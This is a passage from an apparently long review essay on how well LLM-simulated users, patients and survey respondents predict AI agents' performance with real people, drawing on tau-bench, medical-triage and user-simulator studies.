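The size of the error also depended on who the customers were. Seshadri and colleagues recruited white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only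 22 people. The groups differed in both race and dialect, so how people wrote may not explain the whole difference.

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and more than ten points too high for the others. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, so their average was right partly because errors cancelled, and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants under 35, the error was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and differences between countries were not statistically significant.

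### How good is the human yardstick?

Both studies paid people to play customers. A real customer knows she wants a red suitcase, but a participant has to remember it from a paragraph of instructions, along with what to do if red is out of stock and which card to pay with. If she forgets which card to use, the database ends in the wrong state and tau-bench counts this as a failure by the agent.

This probably happened often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged that the user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the human mistakes would also happen at a real support desk, where people misread questions and give the wrong order number. Others happened only because participants were acting on wishes that someone else had written. Real customers wouldn't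 make that second kind of mistake, so the agent might do better with them than with participants, and the figures from simulated users would be less inflated than they look.

Other features of the studies could make people look easier than real customers. No participant had actually lost a parcel or was waiting for money. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations in which an LLM judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey well. In a sample of 51 conversations that a researcher had labelled by hand, the LLM rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. This filter removes spam, but it may also remove the curt and careless people whom simulators fail to imitate. We can't tell from these studies which of the two errors is larger, so 63.6% and 45.2% are better read as results for role-playing participants than as forecasts for a support desk.

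Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that later audits found problems in tau-bench's tasks and scoring, and reply that people and simulators faced the same tasks. The comparison is still fair if a faulty task is equally hard for both. But tau-bench's developers tested their instructions on LLMs, and people may see a second meaning in an instruction that every LLM reads the same way. A participant who acts on that second meaning will lower the agent's score with human users, even though both have acted reasonably.

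Each study had people talk to only one agent, which is the most important limit for a shop choosing between products. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulated part with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, and the simulators ranked in roughly the same order for realism. But no people talked to the second agent, so the experiment can't show whether testing with simulated users would have identified the better of the two.

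### Can simulated users tell which agent is better?

The habits that Zhou and colleagues found in simulated customers could easily favour one agent over another. Suppose one agent is good at drawing details out of people and a second is better at using the database. Simulated customers who volunteer everything take away the first agent's advantage. With invented figures, the first agent might succeed 74% of the time in simulation and 70% with people, while the second succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 60% with people. A shop that relied on the simulation would buy the second agent, which is the worse one with people. Only a study with several agents and real users can show how often such reversals happen.

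*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, a team led by a different Zhou) directly compared how agents rank with real and simulated users. The real users had worked with nine agents for their own purposes, making things such as web apps, games and designs. An LLM judge labelled each user reaction. An agent gained a point whenever the user accepted its work or ended the session, and lost one whenever the user corrected or rejected something. The researchers ranked the agents on about 1,000 real sessions each. Then they had six simulators replay 351 other sessions with the same nine agents, and ranked the agents again.

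They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is unrelated to tau-bench. It is the number of pairs of agents that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones give 0 on average. The best simulator reached 0.67, and one built on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the best simulator put 30 pairs in the right order and the Claude Sonnet 5 simulator put 26. Guessing would get about 18 right.

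This is much better than chance, but even with the best simulator, a shop choosing between two of these agents would have about a one in six chance of ranking them in the wrong order. That would matter little if the two agents were nearly tied, but a lot if one of them was the best agent. The result may also somewhat overstate the agreement, because the same LLM judge labelled both the real and the simulated reactions. If the judge mislabels reactions to one agent's style, it will probably do so in both rankings and make them agree more than they should.

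The simulator that ranked agents best, from an earlier project called SimulatorArena, scored 79 out of 100 for matching the overall behaviour of real users, while the Sonnet 5 simulator scored 87. The simulator from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, scored 82 for overall behaviour but only 33 for ranking, against 57 for SimulatorArena's. With nine agents, the ranking gap between the best simulator and Sonnet 5 is only four pairs of agents, so the order of the simulators is uncertain. Still, the results give a buyer no reason to assume that testing with the most realistic simulator will identify the best product.

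One of the replayed sessions shows how a simulator can miss a real difference between agents. The user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a video channel. One agent drew the logo and banner and saved them as files. The other supplied text prompts that the user could paste into an image generator, but no images. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

Outright bias can also be hard to spot. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and praise it more warmly, that agent's score and rank shifted, but three existing methods for checking simulators missed the change. Those methods mostly check whether each simulated user speaks and acts plausibly, and a user who is slightly too kind to one agent still seems plausible.

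Conversational search provides similar evidence. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) describes a simulated user that ranked twelve search systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66 against the ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. With so few systems, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.90, meaning that the simulated user put between about 43 and 63 of the 66 pairs of systems in the same order as NIST. NIST's ranking is based on assessments of how relevant the search results were, so agreement with it does not show that live users would prefer the same systems.

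A shop also has to choose whether to rank agents by completed tasks or by user satisfaction before it asks whether real customers would produce the same order as simulated ones. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranks 25 agents from simulated conversations, once by whether they verifiably completed the task and once by how satisfied two LLM judges thought the user would be. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on completed tasks. Both judges gave their top three places for satisfaction to OpenAI's agents, although the GPT-5.4 agents ranked only seventh to ninth on completed tasks. The satisfaction ranking may partly reflect the writing style the judges favour.

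## Do simulated users reveal what goes wrong when people ask for advice?

A customer support agent can issue a refund itself, and a program can check whether it did. An LLM that gives advice relies on the person who asked to act on it. For example, it may name the right illness and still not help if the person overlooks the important part of the reply or decides to wait until Monday to get care. Anyone testing such a system has to predict both what the LLM will write to real people and what they will do after reading it.

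Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave the same medical cases to LLMs alone, to members of the public using those LLMs, and to simulated patients using them.

### Ten cases and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten cases about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the answers, listed the conditions each case might indicate, and the researchers combined their lists. The cases contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what was important.

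The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Each participant did at most two cases, which gave 600 answers per group.

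When the LLMs received the full text of a case, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the LLM. Participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So in about 26 of every 100 cases, the LLM could name a relevant condition from the full text but didn't mention one when a person described the symptoms. In at least 34 more, the LLM mentioned a relevant condition but the person's final answer didn't include one.

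Which LLM did best also changed from one stage to the next. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when tested alone and most often in conversation, but its users named the fewest in their final answers. The margins of error overlap in the last two comparisons, so those differences may be due to chance, but the LLMs' scores when tested alone were clearly a poor guide to which one would help people most.

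Part of the final drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained one condition from the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised, which favoured longer lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about level of care allowed only one answer, and the drop there was smaller. The LLMs alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

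### What people left out and what they didn't take up

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of LLM and case, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

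Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all symptoms of a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of LLMs responding inconsistently to similar messages, but they note that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly. The bad advice may therefore have come partly from this omission and partly from the LLM's inconsistency. A simulated patient that always copies "suddenly" from the case description would not show what happens when a user leaves it out.

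People also had trouble using what the LLMs told them. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Some judged the advice by how it sounded, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

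The participants were playing a role, as in the customer-service studies, so real patients might leave out less. But real patients might also be frightened or in pain, which this trial couldn't reproduce.

The abstract understates one of the results. It says that participants with LLMs were "no better than the control group" both at naming relevant conditions and at choosing the level of care. The paper found no statistically significant difference in choosing the level of care, but the controls did significantly better than the users of each LLM at naming conditions. The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which would mean a success rate of at most about 48%, against less than 34.5% with an LLM.

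Bean and colleagues go further on their group's website than in the abstract, saying that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing what to do. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) repeats the abstract's wording and adds that the controls had no AI at all, which isn't quite right because they could use whatever they liked and a few apparently relied on an LLM.

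### The same cases with simulated patients

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it a case and the same two questions, and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use simple language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. In each conversation, GPT-4o talked to one of the three LLMs until it was ready to answer. The researchers ran each combination of LLM and case ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

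| Who gave the final answer | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM alone, with the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient using the LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A participant using the LLM | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation showed that talking to a patient makes it harder to name the condition, but the drop in accuracy was little more than half of the drop with real people. For the level of care, the simulation showed no drop at all, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that people choose the level of care about as well with the LLM's help as the LLM does alone.

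Telling GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge can't remove what it has learned. It was probably more likely than a human participant to mention the important symptoms, and to recognise the right condition when the LLM giving advice suggested it. In a third of the conversations, GPT-4o also played the adviser, so both sides had learned the same medicine.

The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than those of real participants with the same case and LLM. In 26 of the 30 combinations of LLM and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. A simulation like this can't show a developer that an LLM helps some patients and misleads others who have the same illness.

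The researchers also checked whether the simulation identified which cases would be hard for people, by calculating how many percentage points human accuracy rose for each point of simulated accuracy. For the level of care, the figures were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so the GPT-4o figure means that people did about 33 points better on cases where the simulated patients always succeeded than on cases where they always failed. With only ten cases, the margin of error on that difference was 25 points either way, and the margins for the other two LLMs were wide enough to include no relationship. For naming conditions, the figures were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful indication of which cases people would find difficult.

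Bean and colleagues conclude that developers must include people in safety tests. Their results support this for the simulator they tried, which used one LLM and one prompt adapted from earlier medical research, but don't show that every simulated patient would fail in the same way. They added the simulation after registering their plan for the trial.

### Would newer LLMs do better?

The participants used the three LLMs, all from 2024, between August and October of that year. Newer LLMs know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this will help real users or just widen the gap between what an LLM can do alone and what people achieve with it. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current LLMs.

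In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested how well five newer LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. They were responding to a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when it had to choose from four options and could not ask questions. They compared this exam-style format with messages written as a patient might write them, and attributed the failures to the format rather than the LLMs' ability. But the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so their test provides little evidence about what patients would leave out, and none about whether they would follow the advice.

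Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a larger study in which 13,917 real people discussed their symptoms with one of five randomly assigned agents. The agents differed in how freely they conducted the interview, so the study can help show which way of asking questions gets the necessary information from people. Participants received a list of possible conditions and could later enter a diagnosis. Comparing the two would show how good the agent's list was, but not whether participants understood it or went to a doctor in time.

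Better interviewing by the LLM might not be enough to help people much. In the trial, when the LLM mentioned a relevant condition, people gave a correct final answer at most about half the time. If a newer LLM asked better questions and so mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but people were no better at picking it out, they would name one in about 48% of their answers. That is roughly the same as the control group, which had no assigned LLM.

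### Predicting replies and predicting outcomes

Simulated users have worked better for studying the LLM's own replies. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 ways in which LLMs present themselves as human or act like a friend, such as claiming to have feelings, expressing empathy and using the word "I". Gemini 1.5 Pro played users who wanted friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. It had 960 five-turn conversations with each of four LLMs, and other LLMs labelled nearly all the behaviours in the replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so single-question tests would have missed many of them.

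The researchers then instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to show either many or few of these behaviours, and confirmed in simulated conversations that the two versions differed. They randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. People rated how human the chatbot seemed on a five-point scale, giving the version with many of the behaviours an average of 4 and the version with few 3.25. They were also more likely to describe the version with many as if it were a person.

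This is good evidence that the simulation measured something people notice. It is weaker evidence about how often an LLM will behave this way with real users, because the researchers compared only two versions of one LLM that they had deliberately made very different. Two ordinary products might differ too little for people to notice, or might rank differently with real users. But the broad types of behaviour kept the same order of frequency when the researchers used other LLMs and personas to simulate the user.

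This was probably easier than predicting the results of the medical trial, for two reasons. An LLM that tends to express sympathy will do so in response to many different messages, so the simulated user doesn't have to choose exactly the words a person would, whereas a diagnosis may depend on whether the patient says "suddenly". Ibrahim and colleagues also used simulated users only to produce the conversations, and asked people how human the chatbot seemed. In the medical simulation, GPT-4o both described the symptoms and decided what to do about them.

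Predicting outcomes for people thus requires a good prediction of what they will do as well as of how the AI will reply. Even the replies can be hard to predict if they depend on details that people may leave out, as with the medical LLMs. A shop could reasonably use simulated customers to check whether its agent is polite or states the returns deadline correctly, but it would need to observe real customers to find out whether they then post their parcels in time.

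### Patients who say less

Newer patient simulators mostly try to reproduce how patients talk. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, studied 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator controls the medical facts separately from the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% if half the conversations were real.

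Matos and colleagues then used five simulated personas and 1,164 cases to test how four LLMs judged urgency. They found that a patient's communication style could significantly change the result. A test with only articulate, cooperative patients may therefore miss failures that affect others. The 55% shows that the conversations look real, but it doesn't show that an LLM misjudges real patients with a given style as often as it misjudges simulated ones.

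Other simulators model missing information more directly. The one in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets whether a patient's first message discloses little, some or all of the relevant information, using probabilities informed by 10,965 real chatbot conversations. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds patients who describe their symptoms vaguely, to test whether an LLM's questions bring out the details. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the patient's medical facts the same while varying trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. If an LLM consistently does worse with the less forthcoming patients, the cause must therefore be how they communicate.

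Each of these changes should make it easier to find conversations in which the LLM lacks the information it needs. How well the simulated users predict how often such conversations happen depends on what the developers check them against. For *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of three medical chatbots, local staff compared the simulated patients with samples of earlier real conversations and asked for changes until they were satisfied. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* uses a simulator that clinicians had checked for consistency with case descriptions drawn from health records. This check helps prevent the simulated patient from inventing an illness, but it doesn't show that the patient leaves out what a real one would.

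There is much less evidence about what patients do with advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people would use or follow medical chatbots relied largely on what people said they intended to do. Developers can use chat logs to learn how patients describe a headache, but the logs usually end before the patient decides whether to go to hospital.

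## Can simulated users be made to behave more like people?

Most of the simulated customers and patients described so far were assistant models told to play those roles. Post-training rewards an assistant for being clear, patient and cooperative, while a real customer may type as little as possible, remember the order number only partway through the conversation and leave without saying goodbye.

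In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistant models can stop acting like assistants when they play users. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user role only 39% of the time. Otherwise it answered its own question, as an assistant would. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80% of the time, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

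Assistant models also plan differently from people. Wang and colleagues compared 2,124 human conversations with 1,856 simulated ones about trips, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. People more often worked towards a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups' tasks weren't identical, and they didn't always talk to the same assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

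### Instructions and exaggeration

The easiest remedy is to describe the desired behaviour in the prompt. Naous and colleagues told their assistant models to spread information over several messages, write briefly and make occasional typos. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, still gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average likelihood of 3% of being human, against 90% for real users' messages.

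Stronger instructions can have too much effect. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs exaggerate instructions such as "you are an angry customer", adding stage directions like "sniffling" or making long, neatly organised lists of demands. The paper calls this "Directive Amplification".

Different LLMs exaggerate by different amounts. Many tau-bench tasks include instructions about mood and manner, like the one that makes Mei Davis sad and brief. Zhu and colleagues ran the shop tasks with and without these instructions, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. Without them, the agent succeeded 77.2% of the time whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 played the customer. Adding them lowered its success rate to 60.5% with GPT-4o, but only to 75.4% with GPT-5. So if a shop writes "the customer is upset" into its test, the agent's success rate can depend on which LLM plays the customer.

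### Training a model to be the user

Developers can also train a model on what users write. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM-8B was trained to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would stop. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 that had been pretrained but not post-trained as an assistant, which gave better results than starting from the assistant version.

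On a separate set of conversations, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4 on the users' messages, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of the same Llama model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among at each step, so a lower score means better prediction. UserLM-8B also stayed in role 94% of the time when the assistant asked it for the answer, and Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, gave its opening messages an 80% likelihood of being human.

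The researchers then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people did these tasks with the same assistant, so the experiment doesn't show which score is closer to the truth. UserLM-8B conveyed about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and more often added demands of its own, such as forbidding certain programming functions. Real users also omit information and add demands, but if UserLM-8B does so more often than they do, its score will be too low.

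Training a simulated user on artificial conversations would avoid having to collect real ones. Wu and Khatua report in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* that they spent about a month trying this before deciding to collect data from real users.

### Profiles taken from real people

A third approach keeps the general-purpose LLM but gives it a description of a real user. For SimulatorArena, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine LLMs on mathematics problems or documents. GPT-4o turned each conversation into a profile of what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted with the assistant. In tutoring, people wrote about 16 words per message, while simulated students wrote about 90 without a profile and 24 with the best profile.

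People had rated the assistants, and GPT-4o rated the same assistants in the simulated conversations. Dou and colleagues compared the ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Giving the simulated users profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The tutoring result is close to the 0.83 that GPT-4o achieved when it rated the real conversations. Interaction habits, such as asking for clarification, helped most in tutoring, while writing style alone made little difference to either task. However, more detailed profiles also made the simulated users follow fewer of the instructions about how to interact.

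These correlations may overstate how well profiles would work for a new assistant, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation the simulation was meant to reproduce. If a student kept asking for clarification because the tutor was confusing, the profile may describe this as the student's habit, and the simulated student will make the same tutor look bad again.

Zhu and colleagues used WildChat to make 7,275 profiles for simulated users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as to hesitate with "hmm" or "ahh", and quotes the real user's messages as examples. The quotations should limit exaggeration by showing the LLM how strongly to apply each habit. In 600 conversations, GPT-4o judged whether simulated and real users matched on five aspects of behaviour, and profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time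 with or without a profile. On the other four aspects, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, so simulated users with profiles still usually didn't match the real ones.

Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to six LLMs playing tau-bench customers. In the shop tasks, the agent's average success fell from 68.4% to 64.9%, but it rose with two of the LLMs. The choice of LLM still mattered as much, with success ranging from 50.9% to 77.2% without profiles and from 47.7% to 76.3% with them. The average moved in the direction the human studies of tau-bench suggest, but Zhu and colleagues had no human results for this agent, so they couldn't tell whether it moved by the right amount.

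*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) proposes a way to simulate users other than the individuals who were recorded. The method converts conversations into a learned numerical representation of the user, then converts that representation into instructions. Researchers can sample new representations to create users who resemble the recorded ones without copying any of them.

### Why specialised models can score lower

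However, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index in the tau-bench study by Zhou and colleagues. The other three specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the best general-purpose LLM scored 76.0.

The small size of the specialised models can't fully explain their results, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model about the same size as UserLM-8B, scored 69.5. The gap between these two models widens if we leave out customer ratings and the accuracy of the success rate and average only the four behavioural scores, which gives UserLM-8B 54.6 and Qwen2.5-7B 64.1. The way the index combines its parts therefore doesn't explain the gap either. UserLM-8B reacted to errors more like people did, but was much less like them in how it revealed information and asked for clarification.

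The most likely cause is a mismatch between training and task. UserLM-8B learned to work from a brief summary and supply the details itself, whereas a tau-bench customer has to follow a script with exact products, names and second choices. The index compares it with people who were following those scripts, so its scores are weaker evidence of how well UserLM-8B would imitate customers with wishes of their own. Size may still matter, since UserLM-8B beat a smaller version of itself on all six behavioural tests run by Naous and colleagues. But UserLM-8B and Qwen2.5-7B started from different models, so separating the causes would require training the same model for both roles and scoring both versions on the index.

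### Testing with a bad assistant

Like the old booking simulators, an LLM playing a user may fail once the assistant does something new. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) proposes counterfactual validation, which tests whether a simulator still reacts as people would when the assistant is unlike the one in its training data.

In 4,146 conversations, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About 80% of the tasks were randomly assigned to a helpful assistant, and the rest to a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant misread keywords, asked about irrelevant details, offered "fun facts" and used a degraded product search. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn. Their average frustration score was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and their average satisfaction score was 0.38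 with the helpful assistant and 0.23 with the bad one. They also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then tested three simulated shoppers. The first had only written instructions, which included leaving if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at each turn. The third was an LLM trained on the human conversations. For the main test, the second and third used only human conversations with the good assistant, and then had to deal with the bad one.

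The table uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to show how far each simulator's behaviour was from that of people who had used the bad assistant. The statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A value of 0.436 for conversation length means that the share of conversations that had ended by a given turn differed between the simulation and people by up to about 44 percentage points.

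| Behaviour with the bad assistant | Instructions only | Similar conversations as examples | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting recommendations | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

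Both simulators that used human conversations were closer to people on most measures. Like people, they also became more frustrated with the bad assistant and accepted fewer of its recommendations. According to a Google post also called *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), the simulator with only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. But even the better two still differed from people. For comparison, when Meshi and colleagues compared two random groups of human conversations with the good assistant, no measure differed by more than 0.095.

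It is hard to say which training method is best. Meshi and colleagues write that the simulator given examples adapted better than the trained one, but in their results the trained one was closer to people on 8 of the 11 measures. It was also closer to people on 8 measures than the version trained on conversations with both assistants. Leaving out the relevant conversations shouldn't help, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training.

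The distances in the table also don't measure how shoppers react to the bad assistant. A simulated shopper who is always irritable could resemble people using the bad assistant without reacting to it at all. A developer therefore needs to compare how behaviour changes from the good assistant to the bad one in people and in the simulation. Even if the changes match, the comparison covers only one kind of bad assistant.

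### What realism checks can miss

Developers often evaluate simulated users only by asking people whether the messages look real. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated messages from 150 conversations per use case on a three-point scale for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. Such ratings can help identify a simulated customer who talks like an assistant, but not whether too few simulated customers forget their order number.

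A machine can judge many more conversations than people can, but its accuracy depends on its training. In the ConvApparel study, an LLM without special training distinguished real from simulated shoppers only 57% of the time, while a trained version was right 99% of the time. A version trained only to spot a simulator that relied on instructions alone classified nearly all conversations from the trained simulator as human. A simulator may therefore pass only because the judge was trained to detect another simulator's habits.

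A simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words could identify simulated shoppers 92% of the time. The agent's measured success rate may still be accurate if the agent responds the same way to simulated shoppers' vocabulary as to real shoppers'.

Style statistics are easier to interpret and can cover more than message length. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also compares emotion, personal disclosures, knowledge and writing errors. But a simulator can match people on each measure separately and still combine the traits wrongly. If the real customers who write the shortest messages are also the ones who leave out order numbers, a simulation that gives those habits to different customers will have fewer of the hardest conversations.

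Feelings are harder to check because they may not appear in the text. In the ConvApparel study, an LLM's satisfaction ratings correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports (Kendall's tau of 0.165), and human observers did no better (0.155). The LLM and the observers agreed with each other much more (0.579). A simulated customer can therefore seem as satisfied as a real one to outside judges, even when the real customer was annoyed.

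*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instead judges each simulator by training an assistant with it and testing that assistant on tasks from 1,024 real conversations. More realistic simulators produced better assistants. But this doesn't test how well a simulator predicts an assistant's performance with real users. Unusually demanding simulated customers might train an excellent support agent and still make its success rate look too low.

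Suppose every message from our shop's simulator could have come from a real customer. The agent resolves 90% of conversations when the customer gives an order number at the start, and 50% when the customer doesn't. Real customers leave out the order number 40% of the time, and simulated customers 20%. The agent will therefore resolve 74% of real conversations but 82% of simulated ones. A judge who reads one conversation at a time, half of them real, and doesn't know how often customers leave out the number can only guess which are real. A judge who knew both frequencies could call a conversation real whenever the number was missing, but would still be right only 60% of the time.

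A realism test would limit the error in the simulated success rate only if the judge used every available clue. If the agent succeeds ten percentage points more often in simulation, a judge can call every success simulated and every failure real, and be right 55% of the time. So if the best possible judge scores 55%, the success rate can still be wrong by up to ten points. Actual judges overlook clues, so the error could be larger than that when they score 55%.

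The same simulator also gives inaccurate estimates of improvements. Suppose a new version of the agent resolves 80% of conversations that start without an order number, and resolves the rest at the same rate as before.

| | Current agent | New agent | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with real customers | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| Success with simulated customers | 82% | 88% | 6 points |

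The simulated success rate is now only two points too high, so the simulator looks more accurate than before. But it shows only half of the real improvement, so the shop may decide against buying the new agent if it costs more.

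## How is a simulated population checked against real people?

A shop can't tell from one conversation whether too few of its simulated customers leave out their order number. It has to compare the simulated population with a sample of real customers. Social scientists have made most such comparisons, usually with surveys and short experiments rather than support conversations.

### Silicon samples and digital twins

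The simplest way to simulate a population is to describe people by their demographics. A researcher tells an LLM to answer as, for example, a 52-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree who votes Republican, then repeats this with other profiles until the mix resembles the country. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) used profiles like this to reproduce patterns in American political surveys. Researchers now call such a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample.

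A digital twin imitates one particular person, using an interview or the person's earlier answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. To question a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the LLM to imitate that person. The participants answered the same surveys and took part in the same experiments as their twins, then repeated both two weeks later.

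A twin gets some answers right because the interview already contains the relevant information. In a later revision of their paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten, and give the LLM some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

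### Plausible answers and correct percentages

The least demanding check is whether the answers seem plausible. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that validated simulations by asking people to tell human from simulated text, or by asking experts whether the results looked right. But answers that are plausible individually can be implausible as a group, for example if a thousand simulated customers all rate the returns policy 3 out of 5.

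A stricter check compares the percentages who give each answer. Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in January 2026, then put the same questions to digital twins played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Appendix B* (2026) to Pew's report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really* lists 23 questions on which at least one LLM had an average error of five percentage points or less. The two LLMs succeeded on partly different questions. So a simulator that correctly predicts how many of the shop's customers like the returns policy may still be wrong about delivery charges, and another LLM may be wrong about both.

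### The right average with the wrong spread

Suppose the shop asks 1,000 real customers and 1,000 simulated ones to rate its returns policy from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 20% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 3.1 | 1.41 |
| Simulated customers | 0% | 15% | 60% | 25% | 0% | 3.1 | 0.62 |

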